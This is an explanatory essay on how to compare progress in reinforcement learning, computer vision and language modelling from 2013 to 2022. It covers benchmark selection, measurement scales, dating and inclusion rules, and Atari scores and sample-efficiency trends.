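# Comparing progress in reinforcement learning, vision and language from 2013 to 2022: the evidence and the choices behind the graphs

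## The three fields and the question of a common pattern

Between 2013 and 2022, computer systems became much better at playing games, recognising and producing images, and handling text. These gains came from three fields of artificial intelligence research: reinforcement learning, computer vision and language modelling. Each field has its own tests and units, but all three came to rely on deep learning, so it is natural to ask whether they improved in a common pattern. Comparing them on one graph requires a series of choices, some of which determine the answer.

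### What the systems do

Deep learning is a way of training neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units in layers. Each connection between two units has a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm goes through examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network learns the patterns in the examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). In earlier systems, experts wrote special code to turn raw pixels or sentences into useful features before any learning could start (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*). A deep network starts from the pixels and finds the features itself.

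After training, researchers test the network on examples it has not seen and count how many it gets right. If test questions have leaked into the training data, which is known as data contamination, the score comes out too high.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given date. Most graphs of AI progress plot successive states of the art, so they provide little information about typical systems at the time.

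Computer vision covers recognising what a picture shows and, increasingly over this period, making new pictures. A typical recognition benchmark is a set of photographs with one correct label each, and the score is the share that the system labels correctly. Language modelling means training a network to predict the next word of a passage or a missing word, as in "I like ___ sprouts", an example from Bommasani and colleagues. The correct word is already in the text, so the training data needs no human labels and can be enormous.

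In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts and receives rewards. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), for example, the agent sees the screen of an Atari video game, picks one of the legal moves, and gets the change in score that follows as its reward. It learns to pick the moves that bring the most reward in the long run. Nobody tells it which move was right, and the reward for a good move may arrive thousands of steps later.

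Scores are hard to compare even within reinforcement learning. Their scale varies widely between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues counted every gain during training as 1 and every loss as -1. That made learning easier across games, but the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. Comparing games with photographs and text raises a larger version of the same problem.

### Why 2013 to 2022

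In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network for labelling photographs, far outperformed earlier systems on the ImageNet benchmark. The Atari agent followed a year later. Few people who worked on games had expected it. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that people in the field thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that a number of master's students who tried them anyway had confirmed this. The Atari team drew a good deal on computer vision. It even cropped the game screen to a square because its borrowed image-processing code accepted only square pictures.

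A graph that starts in 2013 leaves out the famous jump in vision, which came just before, but includes a jump in games at the very start. Other writers choose earlier dates. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, counts from about 2011, and Bommasani and colleagues date the revival of neural networks to around 2010. Starting the graph in either year would bring in the vision jump.

Towards the end of the period, the fields begin to overlap. By 2021, one network design, the Transformer, was being used for text, images, speech, protein sequences and reinforcement learning (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021). *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues turned all of its data into one long sequence of symbols, as language modellers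 do with text, and trained the network to predict the next word or action. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. It learned by imitating recordings of specialist agents, which still played better than it did, and not from rewards. There is no good answer to whether that counts as progress in reinforcement learning or in language modelling, so once systems like this hold the records, it is harder to plot a separate line for each field.

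### A comparison by pictures

*Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is the best-known comparison of the fields. It uses examples rather than a common measure, and covers four domains: vision, games, language and science. Image generators went from basic shapes to photorealistic pictures and then to video. Game-playing agents went from simple Atari games to strategy games that require long-term planning. Language models began to reason and write code, and in science AI systems made breakthroughs in protein folding and mathematical proof.

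Ngo draws three conclusions. Progress has been so fast that it is getting hard to name tasks AI can't do. Most of that progress came from running simple algorithms at larger scale, and less of it from deeper theoretical understanding. Most experts didn't foresee it, and those who did often also warn that artificial general intelligence could threaten human existence.

The examples show that the change was large. A reader needs no statistics to see that a convincing photograph is better than a blurry shape from a few years earlier. H2O's *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an open casebook, goes further. It introduces the essay by asking readers to extrapolate the improvements for another few years and say what the systems will be able to do then.

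A pair of pictures isn't enough to extrapolate from, because extrapolation needs a rate, which is the amount of improvement divided by the time it took. The dates under the pictures give the time, but the pictures show only that the later one is better, not by how much. Two points also fit any shape of curve, including a steady climb, a long plateau followed by a jump, or an early jump that then levelled off. An author who wants to illustrate progress will also sensibly choose a striking example, which may not be typical. And once an image passes for a photograph, later improvements, such as more faithful response to instructions, may not show in it.

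These objections don't apply to one part of Ngo's case, the growth in computation, which the essay puts at millions of times over about a decade. Computation can be counted, so its growth rate can be calculated, which isn't possible from two pictures of a face. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or one every six months over ten years.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that the fields share a common growth pattern can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

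A common pattern can mean that the three fields improved along the same shape of curve, such as steady progress or a slow start followed by faster progress. It can also mean that they improved at the same yearly rate, or that their jumps, meaning unusually large gains, came at the same time.

Take two invented fields, A and B, with these best scores:

| Year | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10 | 10 |
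| 2014 | 12 | 15 |
| 2015 | 14 | 20 |
| 2016 | 24 | 45 |
| 2017 | 26 | 50 |

Fields A and B both jump in 2016, but A gains 16 points in four years, or 4 a year, while B gains 40, or 10 a year. The shared timing supports the suspicion that a new chip or training method lifted both fields in 2016. Using A's rate to predict B's progress, however, would give a badly wrong answer. If B's large gain had come in 2014 and its other gains had stayed the same, its average rate would be unchanged, but its timing would no longer match A's.

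The shapes in the table match as well, since every gain in B is two and a half times the gain in A. When two shapes match, apart from a possible delay, a line of algebra holds the three claims together. Write A(t) and B(t) for the scores in year t. Then

B(t) = a × A(t − d) + b

for some positive number a, some shift b and some delay of d years. The same shape means that numbers of this kind exist. The same rate means that a is 1. The same timing means that d is 0. In the table a is 2.5, b is -15 and d is 0. Real fields will never fit so neatly, and two fields with different shapes can still share an average rate or a year of rapid gains, which is why each claim needs its own test.

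### What kind of number is a score?

Comparing the rates in the table means assuming that a point in field A is worth as much as a point in field B. Suppose B's benchmark awards 2.5 points wherever A's awards one. Dividing B's gains by 2.5 then removes the difference in rate, without any change in the systems. So before comparing rates, one has to know which comparisons the scores support.

The usual vocabulary for this comes from psychology. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, without its members coming much closer to agreement. The psychologist Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how one can change the numbers and still keep them useful.

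An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, but the ranking doesn't show how much harder it is. Any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences, but the zero is a convention. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as warm as 10, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit. Calendar dates are also on an interval scale. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Lengths, periods of time and counts of eggs are on ratio scales.

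Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements by type of scale. Leaderboard rank is ordinal. Training time, energy use and the number of weights in a network are on ratio scales. An interval scale of capability is still hypothetical. Perrier's example is a score estimated from many tests with a statistical model, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that researchers dispute whether even such a score has equal steps.

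A benchmark score counts correct answers, so 80 is exactly twice 40. But most claims about progress are about ability, and as a measure of ability the score may be only ordinal, since the last twenty questions can be far harder than the first twenty.

Each of the three claims asks something different of the scale.

Testing whether progress has the same shape in different fields requires an interval scale within each field, because whether a line is straight or bends upwards depends on equal steps being equal. The fields can keep their own units and zeros, since changing these only alters a and b in the equation above. An ordinal scale can't show whether the shapes match. Replacing the scores in the table with their ranks gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for both fields, as it would for any two fields that set a new record every year.

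Showing that two fields progressed at the same rate requires more of the scales used to measure them. If "the same rate" means equal gains in ability per year, the two fields need interval scales with the same unit. If it means equal percentage growth or equal doubling times, each field needs a ratio scale, but the units can differ. This is one advantage of comparing computation and cost.

The kind of scale needed to say when a jump happened depends on what counts as a jump. If a jump is the moment when a system first beats a stated human score, it is enough to know the order of the scores. If it is an unusually large gain, the sizes of gains matter and the claim needs an interval scale. The choice of measure can then change which year had the jump. Suppose a system labels 50% of photographs correctly in one year, 80% in the next and 98% in the year after. The first gain is larger in percentage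 points, 30 against 18. The second is larger when measured by the factor by which errors fall, since they fall from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, and then from 20% to 2%, a factor of ten.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply these rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that users of Stevens's categories ignore both the old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal numbers often leads to fruitful results. Researchers who evaluate search engines have also kept averaging. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) cites proofs that some of their most popular scores are not interval scales, and states that no experimental paper is known to have stopped averaging scores for that reason. It is probably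 sensible to do the arithmetic and then check the conclusion on another reasonable scale, because a conclusion that holds on only one scale may reflect the choice of scale more than the systems being compared.

### The steps of building a comparative graph

1. Choose the benchmarks and milestones that will stand for each field, and settle which date a result gets.
2. Collect the record of each field, first reinforcement learning, then vision, then language, with the scores and the conditions behind them.
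3. Give the scores a common zero and unit, for instance from the first reported result and from a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people.
4. Choose the shape of the axis, so that equal distances on it stand either for equal gains in points or for something else, such as equal proportional cuts in errors.
5. Try measures that do not depend on a single benchmark: one ability figure estimated from many tests, or the computation that a given result requires.
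6. Fit a curve to each field, and test shape, rate and timing one at a time.

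## Choosing benchmarks, milestones and dates

The first step in building a comparative graph is to decide what each point represents. Points can be successive best scores on one benchmark, which form a series, or milestones, which are single events such as the first win by a program against a Go champion.

### A series or a list of firsts

A series of benchmark scores shows how much performance rose and when, but a milestone shows only the date it was reached. For example, the date a program beat a champion doesn't show whether the program had improved steadily for twenty years or mostly in the last year.

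Picking a threshold reduces a series of scores to a milestone, from which the series can't be recovered. A graph of milestones would also put the breakthrough in vision three years later than a graph of scores. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) dates the first method to surpass human performance on ImageNet to 2015. In the ImageNet contest results collected in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), the largest fall in the error rate came in 2012, from 25.8% to 16.4%.

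Milestones are also biased by hindsight, because people usually name them after somebody has reached them. A list made this way leaves out failures, so it makes every field look successful. A list written in advance is much better evidence, because readers can check years later whether the milestones were reached. Eckersley and Nasser's collection has one milestone set in advance, marked as unsolved: a single system that solves every other solved problem in the collection.

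Milestones are still useful for comparing the timing of progress, as long as the bar is equally high in each field. If the milestone for games is beating a world champion and the milestone for vision is matching an ordinary person, which is much easier, the gap between their dates is weak evidence about how the fields compare. Eckersley and Nasser sorted problems by whether most capable people, only the very best people or organisations, or nobody could solve them. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with". Claims about the shape or rate of progress require a series of measurements over time.

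### What benchmark curves look like

Most benchmarks have results from too few dates to show much of a trend. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 in vision and 1,318 in language, from Papers with Code, a website that compiled published scores. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The survey leaves out reinforcement learning.

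To classify the curves by shape, Ott and colleagues kept those with at least five records spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, because one benchmark can have several scoring rules. They rescaled the curves to a common height and length, then used a neural network to group similar curves into three clusters.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
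| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then few or none | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

So no single shape is typical, even within these two fields. The rescaling removes the size of the gains and the time they took, so two curves in one cluster may have very different rates of improvement. The shares also describe only about one benchmark in six. A test that researchers tried twice and then left has too few results to be included, so it doesn't count as stagnant.

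A curve can go flat because methods stopped improving, because researchers lost interest, or because scores reached the most that the test allows. Only the last of these is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure it on 60 language benchmarks. They took the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divided it by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that luck alone would produce. If the result is R, their saturation index is

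S = exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when luck could explain the gap and close to 0 when it couldn't. By this measure nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones more often.

That share depends heavily on how one estimates the effect of chance on scores. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%. Their method gives a saturation index of 0.96, which they label very high. Counting all 400 questions gives 0.44, which is moderate. When they counted every question across their own set of benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band, although the ranking changed little. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all scored about 30% would look saturated, as Akhtar and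 colleagues acknowledge.

Ott and colleagues also tracked abandoned benchmarks, which they defined as those with no further results from a given year onwards. They don't report what share of all benchmarks were abandoned. Very few met the definition before 2020 and many more did afterwards, with the highest number in 2021. Part of that rise is probably due to where the data end, since a benchmark looks abandoned if the data stop during a long gap between its results.

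Vision and language differed in when progress came. In vision, intense work on image classification began in 2013, and researchers were still setting records on that task in 2021. Progress on other vision tasks varied so much that Ott and colleagues found no simple pattern. In language, records first became frequent between 2014 and 2016, on tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. Gains were modest until 2018, and large gains clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. When the number of active benchmarks peaked in 2020, vision had 1,100 and language had 432.

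This is some evidence against shared timing, but the measure of a gain weakens it. Ott and colleagues divided each gain by the total gain on that benchmark:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first result)

If scores go from 50 to 60 to 70, each step counts as half of the total gain. If a later system reaches 90, each of those steps counts as only a quarter. Large late gains therefore make earlier ones look small, which may partly explain why progress in language appears slow before 2018.

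### Where the scores come from

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, tried to collect scores from across AI in one place. EFF said in its launch post that no good single source existed, and that it wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon need legal, political and safety work. Eckersley and Nasser organised the collection by problem (such as recognising objects), metric (usually a particular test) and measurement (the score of one system at one time). They merged older collections, including a history of computer chess and a website on vision benchmarks, and filled gaps from the research literature. The collection covers games, vision and language in a common format, which makes it unusually suitable for comparing the three. But it needed constant manual work, and nobody has updated it since 2017.

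Papers with Code, which launched in 2018, imported EFF's tables and several other public collections using a tool called *sota extractor*. Authors and third parties could also submit scores, and the site became a standard reference. It joined Facebook AI in 2019 and disappeared in mid-2025. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) report in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that the lost material, which includes historical score tables, cannot be fully recovered.

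Much of the Papers with Code data survives. The *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, includes evaluation tables. Ott and colleagues deposited a curated dataset from a July 2022 export, which suits the period 2013 to 2022 well. The replacements are less suitable. Hugging Face's own leaderboards require models to be publicly available on its platform, which excludes many older results. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels Rogge, 2026) describes a revival with about 3,000 evaluations, starting with models that a current software library supports.

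Papers with Code was far from complete even at its height. Ott and colleagues took 20 random datasets, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365. Fourteen of these had set a record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers in all. The site listed 95, about a third. With only 14 such papers in the sample, the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to a half.

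Ott and colleagues considered this good enough for studying benchmarks in bulk. Missing records are a more serious problem for a graph built on a handful of series. If the records on a test were 80, 83, 86 and 89, and the middle two are missing, the graph shows one jump of nine points instead of three small steps. The average slope is still right, but the graph may show jumps at the wrong times.

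### What researchers choose to measure

A complete record of published scores would still give a skewed picture of a field, because researchers choose what to test and what to publish.

Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress. According to Ott and colleagues, fewer new language benchmarks appeared in 2020, and most of them tested inference and reasoning, probably because models were getting better at those tasks. Tasks that people care about can go unmeasured. The same group had earlier compared what clinicians wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks and found none for the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation.

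When a test becomes too easy, researchers move on to other tests, so a graph of its results may end before progress levels off. The ImageNet contest ended in 2017. According to the AI Index, researchers continued to report gradual improvements on the same images, but a graph of contest winners would leave out those slower years.

Harder tests eventually replace easy ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test how well a system sorts small pictures into 10 and 100 categories. In the tables of Eckersley and Nasser, one network from 2014 scores 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% on CIFAR-100. A graph that switched from the first test to the second that year would show a fall of 18 points even though the system hadn't changed. Leaving out the harder test would instead make progress seem to stop once scores on the easy one neared the maximum.

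A benchmark's popularity also matters, because a steep curve may partly reflect the number of people working on it. Among datasets with first results in 2018, about a fifth in each field appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. Surveys of benchmarks can strengthen this bias towards popular tests. For example, Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in developers' reports but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, then added others from well-cited papers and targeted searches.

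Finally, failed approaches often go unpublished. This hides how much work each gain took, though it doesn't directly change a line of records, since a failure wouldn't have set one. It can also make a lucky result look like progress. Suppose twenty teams try methods no better than the current best, which scores 80% on a test of 400 questions. Chance moves each score by about two points, or by less when the systems make the same mistakes. The luckiest team might reach 83% and publish a new record, while the other nineteen publish nothing.

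### Which date a result gets

A result can have at least three dates: when the preprint is posted, when a conference or journal publishes the paper, and when other people can use the system. A contest result also has the date it was announced. Eckersley and Nasser date AlexNet's ImageNet result to 13 October 2012, when the contest results came out, but date a CIFAR-10 result from the same paper to 3 December. Many of their other entries are dated 1 July, apparently because only the year was known. An error of a few months hardly matters on a ten-year graph, but it matters for a claim that one field jumped half a year after another.

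The preprint date is usually best for comparing timing because it is closest to when other researchers learned of the result. Whatever the rule, it should be the same for every field. Using preprint dates for games and conference dates for vision would add a false delay between the two fields, distorting d in the equation for matching curves.

A constant delay between posting a paper and presenting it at a conference doesn't change the slope, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster when results are plotted by conference date. For example, if scores rise by 42 points between results posted in 2013 and 2020, the slope is 6 points a year. If the first paper took a year to reach a conference and the last had no delay, conference dates spread the same gain over six years, and the slope becomes 7 points a year.

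Even a consistent dating rule can place a score years before anyone reported it. For many of its series, the AI Index (2022) uses the year in which a paper first appeared as a preprint, but takes the score from the paper's latest version. If a team posted a paper in 2019 and improved its result in a 2021 revision, the graph would show the better score in 2019. For tests of faked-video detection, the AI Index uses the year in which the method was introduced, even if the test came later. One method on its FaceForensics++ graph dates from 2016, about three years before the paper that presented that benchmark. Using the method's year is reasonable for tracing when a capability first existed, but it doesn't show when anyone knew about it.

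The same report leaves out 2017 and 2019 from its series for YOLO, a family of object detectors, because it found no improvement in those years. Joining the remaining points with straight lines makes the gains look steady, whereas a line tracking the best result to date would stay flat and then step up.

### Which systems to admit

A graph of all results and a graph of only record-setting results can lead to opposite conclusions. Eckersley and Nasser list 55 results on CIFAR-10. The best, 96.5%, dates from February 2015, and none of the 29 later entries beats it, so the record line is flat until the list ends in July 2017. Yet the average listed result rises from 91.2% in 2015 to 94.1% in 2016 and 95.1% in 2017, so published systems were improving even though the record did not change. The list may have missed some records.

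A system's score also depends on its training data. Eckersley and Nasser recommend defining a metric by the training data as well as the task. In one of their examples, systems in 2017 had solved bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises, when trained on 10,000 examples of each type but not when trained on 1,000. Whether bAbI counts as solved therefore depends on how much training data the metric allows. For some benchmarks, the AI Index plots results with and without extra training data separately.

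Ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks, raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In the CIFAR-10 table, one method from 2017 scores 94.6% as a single network and 95.6% as an ensemble. Computation is harder to handle because the amount used grew so much over the period. If a graph sets no limit on computation, a rising line reflects both better methods and more computation. A fixed limit shows what better methods achieved with the same amount of computation, but may exclude the systems that people most want to know about.

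Some results have to be included or excluded case by case. For example, the ImageNet table lists an error rate of 4.6% from April 2015 that is labelled "withdrawn". Including it splits the fall from 7.4% in 2014 to 3.6% in December 2015 into two smaller steps.

Five invented results show how much one rule can change:

| Year | Score | Extra training data? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70 | No |
| 2017 | 73 | No |
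| 2018 | 76 | No |
| 2019 | 88 | Yes |
| 2020 | 82 | No |

If the graph includes every system, the record rises from 70 to 88 in four years, or 4.5 points a year, with a jump of 12 points in 2019 and no progress in 2020. If it excludes systems that use extra data, the record rises from 70 to 82, a steady 3 points a year. Including those systems therefore raises the annual rate by half and makes 2019 look exceptional. Both graphs are correct, but it would be a mistake to use one rule for vision and the other for language and then report that the fields differ.

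### Checking a set of tests

These checks help in judging whether a chosen set of tests represents its field:

1. List the main tasks that people in the field worked on, including those with no good benchmark, and see how many the set covers.
2. Find out who chose the tests and when. Tests fixed before the results came in are better evidence than tests picked afterwards.
3. Count the results on each test, and the separate teams and dates behind them.
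4. Check that each test could still separate the best systems at the end of the period, and that early systems could do better than chance.
5. Where one test replaces another, look for systems that took both.
6. Estimate how many records the source has missed, for instance by searching a sample of papers by hand.
7. Use the same rules for dates, training data, ensembles and computation in every field. Where that is impossible, state the difference on the graph.
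8. Redraw the graph without the most popular test. If the conclusion changes, it is about that test and not yet about the field.

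## The reinforcement learning record

Atari video games provide the longest series of comparable scores in reinforcement learning. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets a program play Atari 2600 console games. Companies wrote those games to entertain people, so researchers couldn't shape them to suit their methods.

### The Atari suite and its human baseline

The 2013 Atari agent, DQN (deep Q-network), played seven games. A 2015 version played 49, and a later paper added eight more, as Dorner (2021) recounts in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. Those 57 games became the standard suite. An agent normally trains on each game separately but with the same settings, so that nobody can tailor it to one game.

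For the human baseline, professional game testers practised each game for about two hours and then played it repeatedly. Their average score counts as 100%, and the average score of random button-pressing counts as 0%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, lists the reference values. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the testers scored 30.5. Rainbow, an agent from 2017, scored 417.5, so its human-normalised score is

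(417.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 415.8 / 28.8 = 14.44, or 1,444%.

A score of 100% equals the human baseline in every game, but higher scores aren't comparable between games, because how far a score can exceed the baseline depends mostly on how the game awards points. A perfect game of Pong scores only 118%, while a perfect game of Boxing scores 832%. In James Bond, where points keep accumulating, one agent has reached 226,717%.

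### The scores

| Agent | Date | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 79% | – |
| Rainbow | October 2017 | 200 million | 231% | 874% |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 434% | 1,696% |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | November 2019 | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
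| Agent57 | March 2020 | 90 billion | 1,933% | 4,766% |
| GDI-H3 | June 2021 | 200 million | 1,146% | 9,621% |

A frame is one screen image, and the console produces 60 a second. Most of the figures come from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced MuZero. DQN's median comes from the 2017 paper that introduced Rainbow.

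Rainbow combined six improvements to DQN. Ape-X and R2D2 gathered experience from many copies of a game running in parallel. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions to plan, and its Reanalyze version learned more from each frame by reusing old games. Agent57, whose scores come from Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), switched between exploratory and score-seeking styles of play. GDI-H3, which Fan and Xiao (2022) describe in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, also adjusted its mix of styles as it learned. The table dates GDI-H3 by an earlier preprint, and using the 2022 paper's date would move the entry a year later.

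Papers can report different scores for the same agent. Badia and colleagues list MuZero's median score as 2,382%, a sixth higher than the figure in MuZero's own paper. A graph that combined figures from the two papers could show a gain or loss that didn't happen.

### Why the mean, the median and the capped mean disagree

The comparison in Badia and colleagues shows how much depends on the way one combines 57 scores:

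| | R2D2 | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,622% | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 1,936% | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 94% | 90% | 100% |
| 5th percentile | 50% | 0.03% | 117% |
| Games above the human baseline | 52 | 51 | 57 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median of the three but the lowest capped mean. It scored extremely high in some games but no better than random play in a few others, such as Venture. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the testers at all 57 games.

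Games with no practical ceiling on their scores affect a mean most. GDI-H3's James Bond score of 226,717%, mentioned above, accounts for about 3,980 percentage points (226,717 / 57) of its 9,621% mean. Without that game, its mean would be about 5,740%.

The median has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the middle of the ranking. GDI-H3's median is its score in Robotank, which ranks 29th of the 57 games by score. Its scores in the 28 games below Robotank could all fall to zero without changing the median. Capping each score at 100% emphasizes the weak games but hides all progress beyond the level of a tester with two hours' practice.

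These choices determine when progress on Atari appears to stop, although the resulting accounts are all accurate. The capped mean reached its highest possible value with Agent57 in March 2020. The highest median in the table is MuZero's, from November 2019, but the mean nearly doubled between MuZero and GDI-H3. Our World in Data's *Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games* plots the mean, so its record line passes through Rainbow, R2D2, MuZero and GDI-H3 and leaves out Agent57.

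### How much came from more practice

Between DQN and Agent57, the largest number of frames used per game rose from 200 million to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase. Dorner calculates that it doubled about every seven months. At normal playing speed, 200 million frames would take 38.6 days and 90 billion would take 47.6 years. Faster computing made this increase possible. DQN trained for 9.5 days, while MuZero processed a hundred times as many frames in 12 hours on far more hardware.

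To separate the effect of better methods from that of more training frames, Dorner compared two record lines for the median. The record doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. The unrestricted record therefore doubled nearly twice in the time the restricted record took to double once. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from extra frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per frame. The split is rough because there are few data points, especially on the unrestricted line.

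Dorner also turned the question round and asked how much practice agents needed to reach a fixed score. If an agent needs S frames to reach it, its sample efficiency is

sample efficiency = 1 / S

so an agent that needs 50 million frames is four times as efficient as one that needs 200 million. Dorner gathered published training curves, which plot an agent's score against the frames it has seen, and read off where each curve first reached DQN's median. The lowest number of frames so far gave the state of the art on each publication date, and Dorner fitted an exponential curve to those values. Efficiency doubled every 11 months. With the higher scores of three later agents as the target, it doubled every 10, 15 and 18 months.

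Progress was uneven within these trends. Agents improved quickly in 2015 and then hardly at all in 2016. C51, published in 2017, was only slightly more efficient than an agent from more than a year and a half earlier. But C51 predicted a range of possible future scores, while earlier agents predicted only the average, and this idea led to rapid further gains. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a new idea before they could find more.

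How the curve is fitted can matter more than the data. For the target set by C51, Dorner's main method gives a doubling time of 17.8 months. Using only the dates on which the record changed gives 1.2 months, while treating the record as a continuous line up to August 2020, including flat stretches, gives 42.6 months. The record for that target changed only once in three years, so the result depends almost entirely on how the method treats the periods without a change. The three methods agree much more closely for DQN's score, which has more changes to fit, giving 8.2 to 12.2 months.

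Some of the measured gain came from a change in researchers' goals. Retuning Rainbow's settings for short training made it more than ten times as efficient on a smaller set of games, with essentially the same algorithm. Early teams had little reason to save frames, which were easy to generate in a simulator, so their agents may look less efficient than they could have been. DQN's training curve also did not reach its reported final score, which may exaggerate the improvement since then.

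Dorner applied the same method to simulated robots that learn to walk, run or catch a ball. Average doubling times were 11 months when the agent received the exact positions of its joints and 5 months when it saw only images. The second trend can't last long, because if it continued, an agent would be able to learn one of the walking tasks from a single frame within six and a half years.

The target matters just as much on harder tasks. Agent57 beat the testers at 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass the last one, Skiing. In September 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, by Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, presented an agent that reached the same goal in 390 million frames. A 200-fold gain in 30 months means a doubling every four months, far faster than Dorner's trends. But the figure of 200 depends on the slowest game. For the median game the gain was 35-fold,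 or a doubling about every six months. The first solution to a hard problem is often wasteful, so efficiency can rise very quickly soon afterwards.

### Human experts and stricter rules

The testers' two hours of practice set a modest standard. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) collected human world records for 58 Atari games. On the usual scale, where the testers score 100%, the median is about 4,400% for the world records and about 200% for Rainbow. An agent can therefore score well above the "human level" used in most Atari papers and still be far below the best human players.

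They then rescaled the scores so that the world record, rather than the tester's score, counted as 100%. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% on this scale. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow again under stricter rules, its median fell to 2.61%. Under these rules, the game sometimes repeated the previous action, so an agent couldn't memorise a perfect sequence of moves. The agent also had to choose from all 18 joystick actions, including useless ones, and no longer got a signal during training when it lost a life.

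That fall of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under matching rules. So changing the rules between two papers could hide nearly all the progress from 2015 to 2017, or make it look nearly twice as large. Most of these results come from only one training run per game, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Time limits also affect scores. In Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows in proportion to the time allowed. Changing the limit from 5 minutes to 30 multiplies the score by about six without any change in skill. Several leading agents have nearly identical scores in such games because they all play until time runs out. This is a form of saturation, even though the scores are far above 100%. Many human records took hours of play, so a 30-minute limit can also prevent an agent from matching them.

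Agents also made progress against this standard. Fan and Xiao report that GDI-H3 beat 22 human world records in 2021. It still fell short of the other 35, about a year after Agent57 had beaten the testers in all 57 games.

### The problem of few training runs

Training is partly random, so the same algorithm can score well in one run and poorly in the next. Averaging over many runs would solve this, but five runs on more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Five or fewer runs have been common since DQN.

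Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a shorter test with 26 games and about two hours of play in each. They then drew small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated the medians that a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied so widely that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

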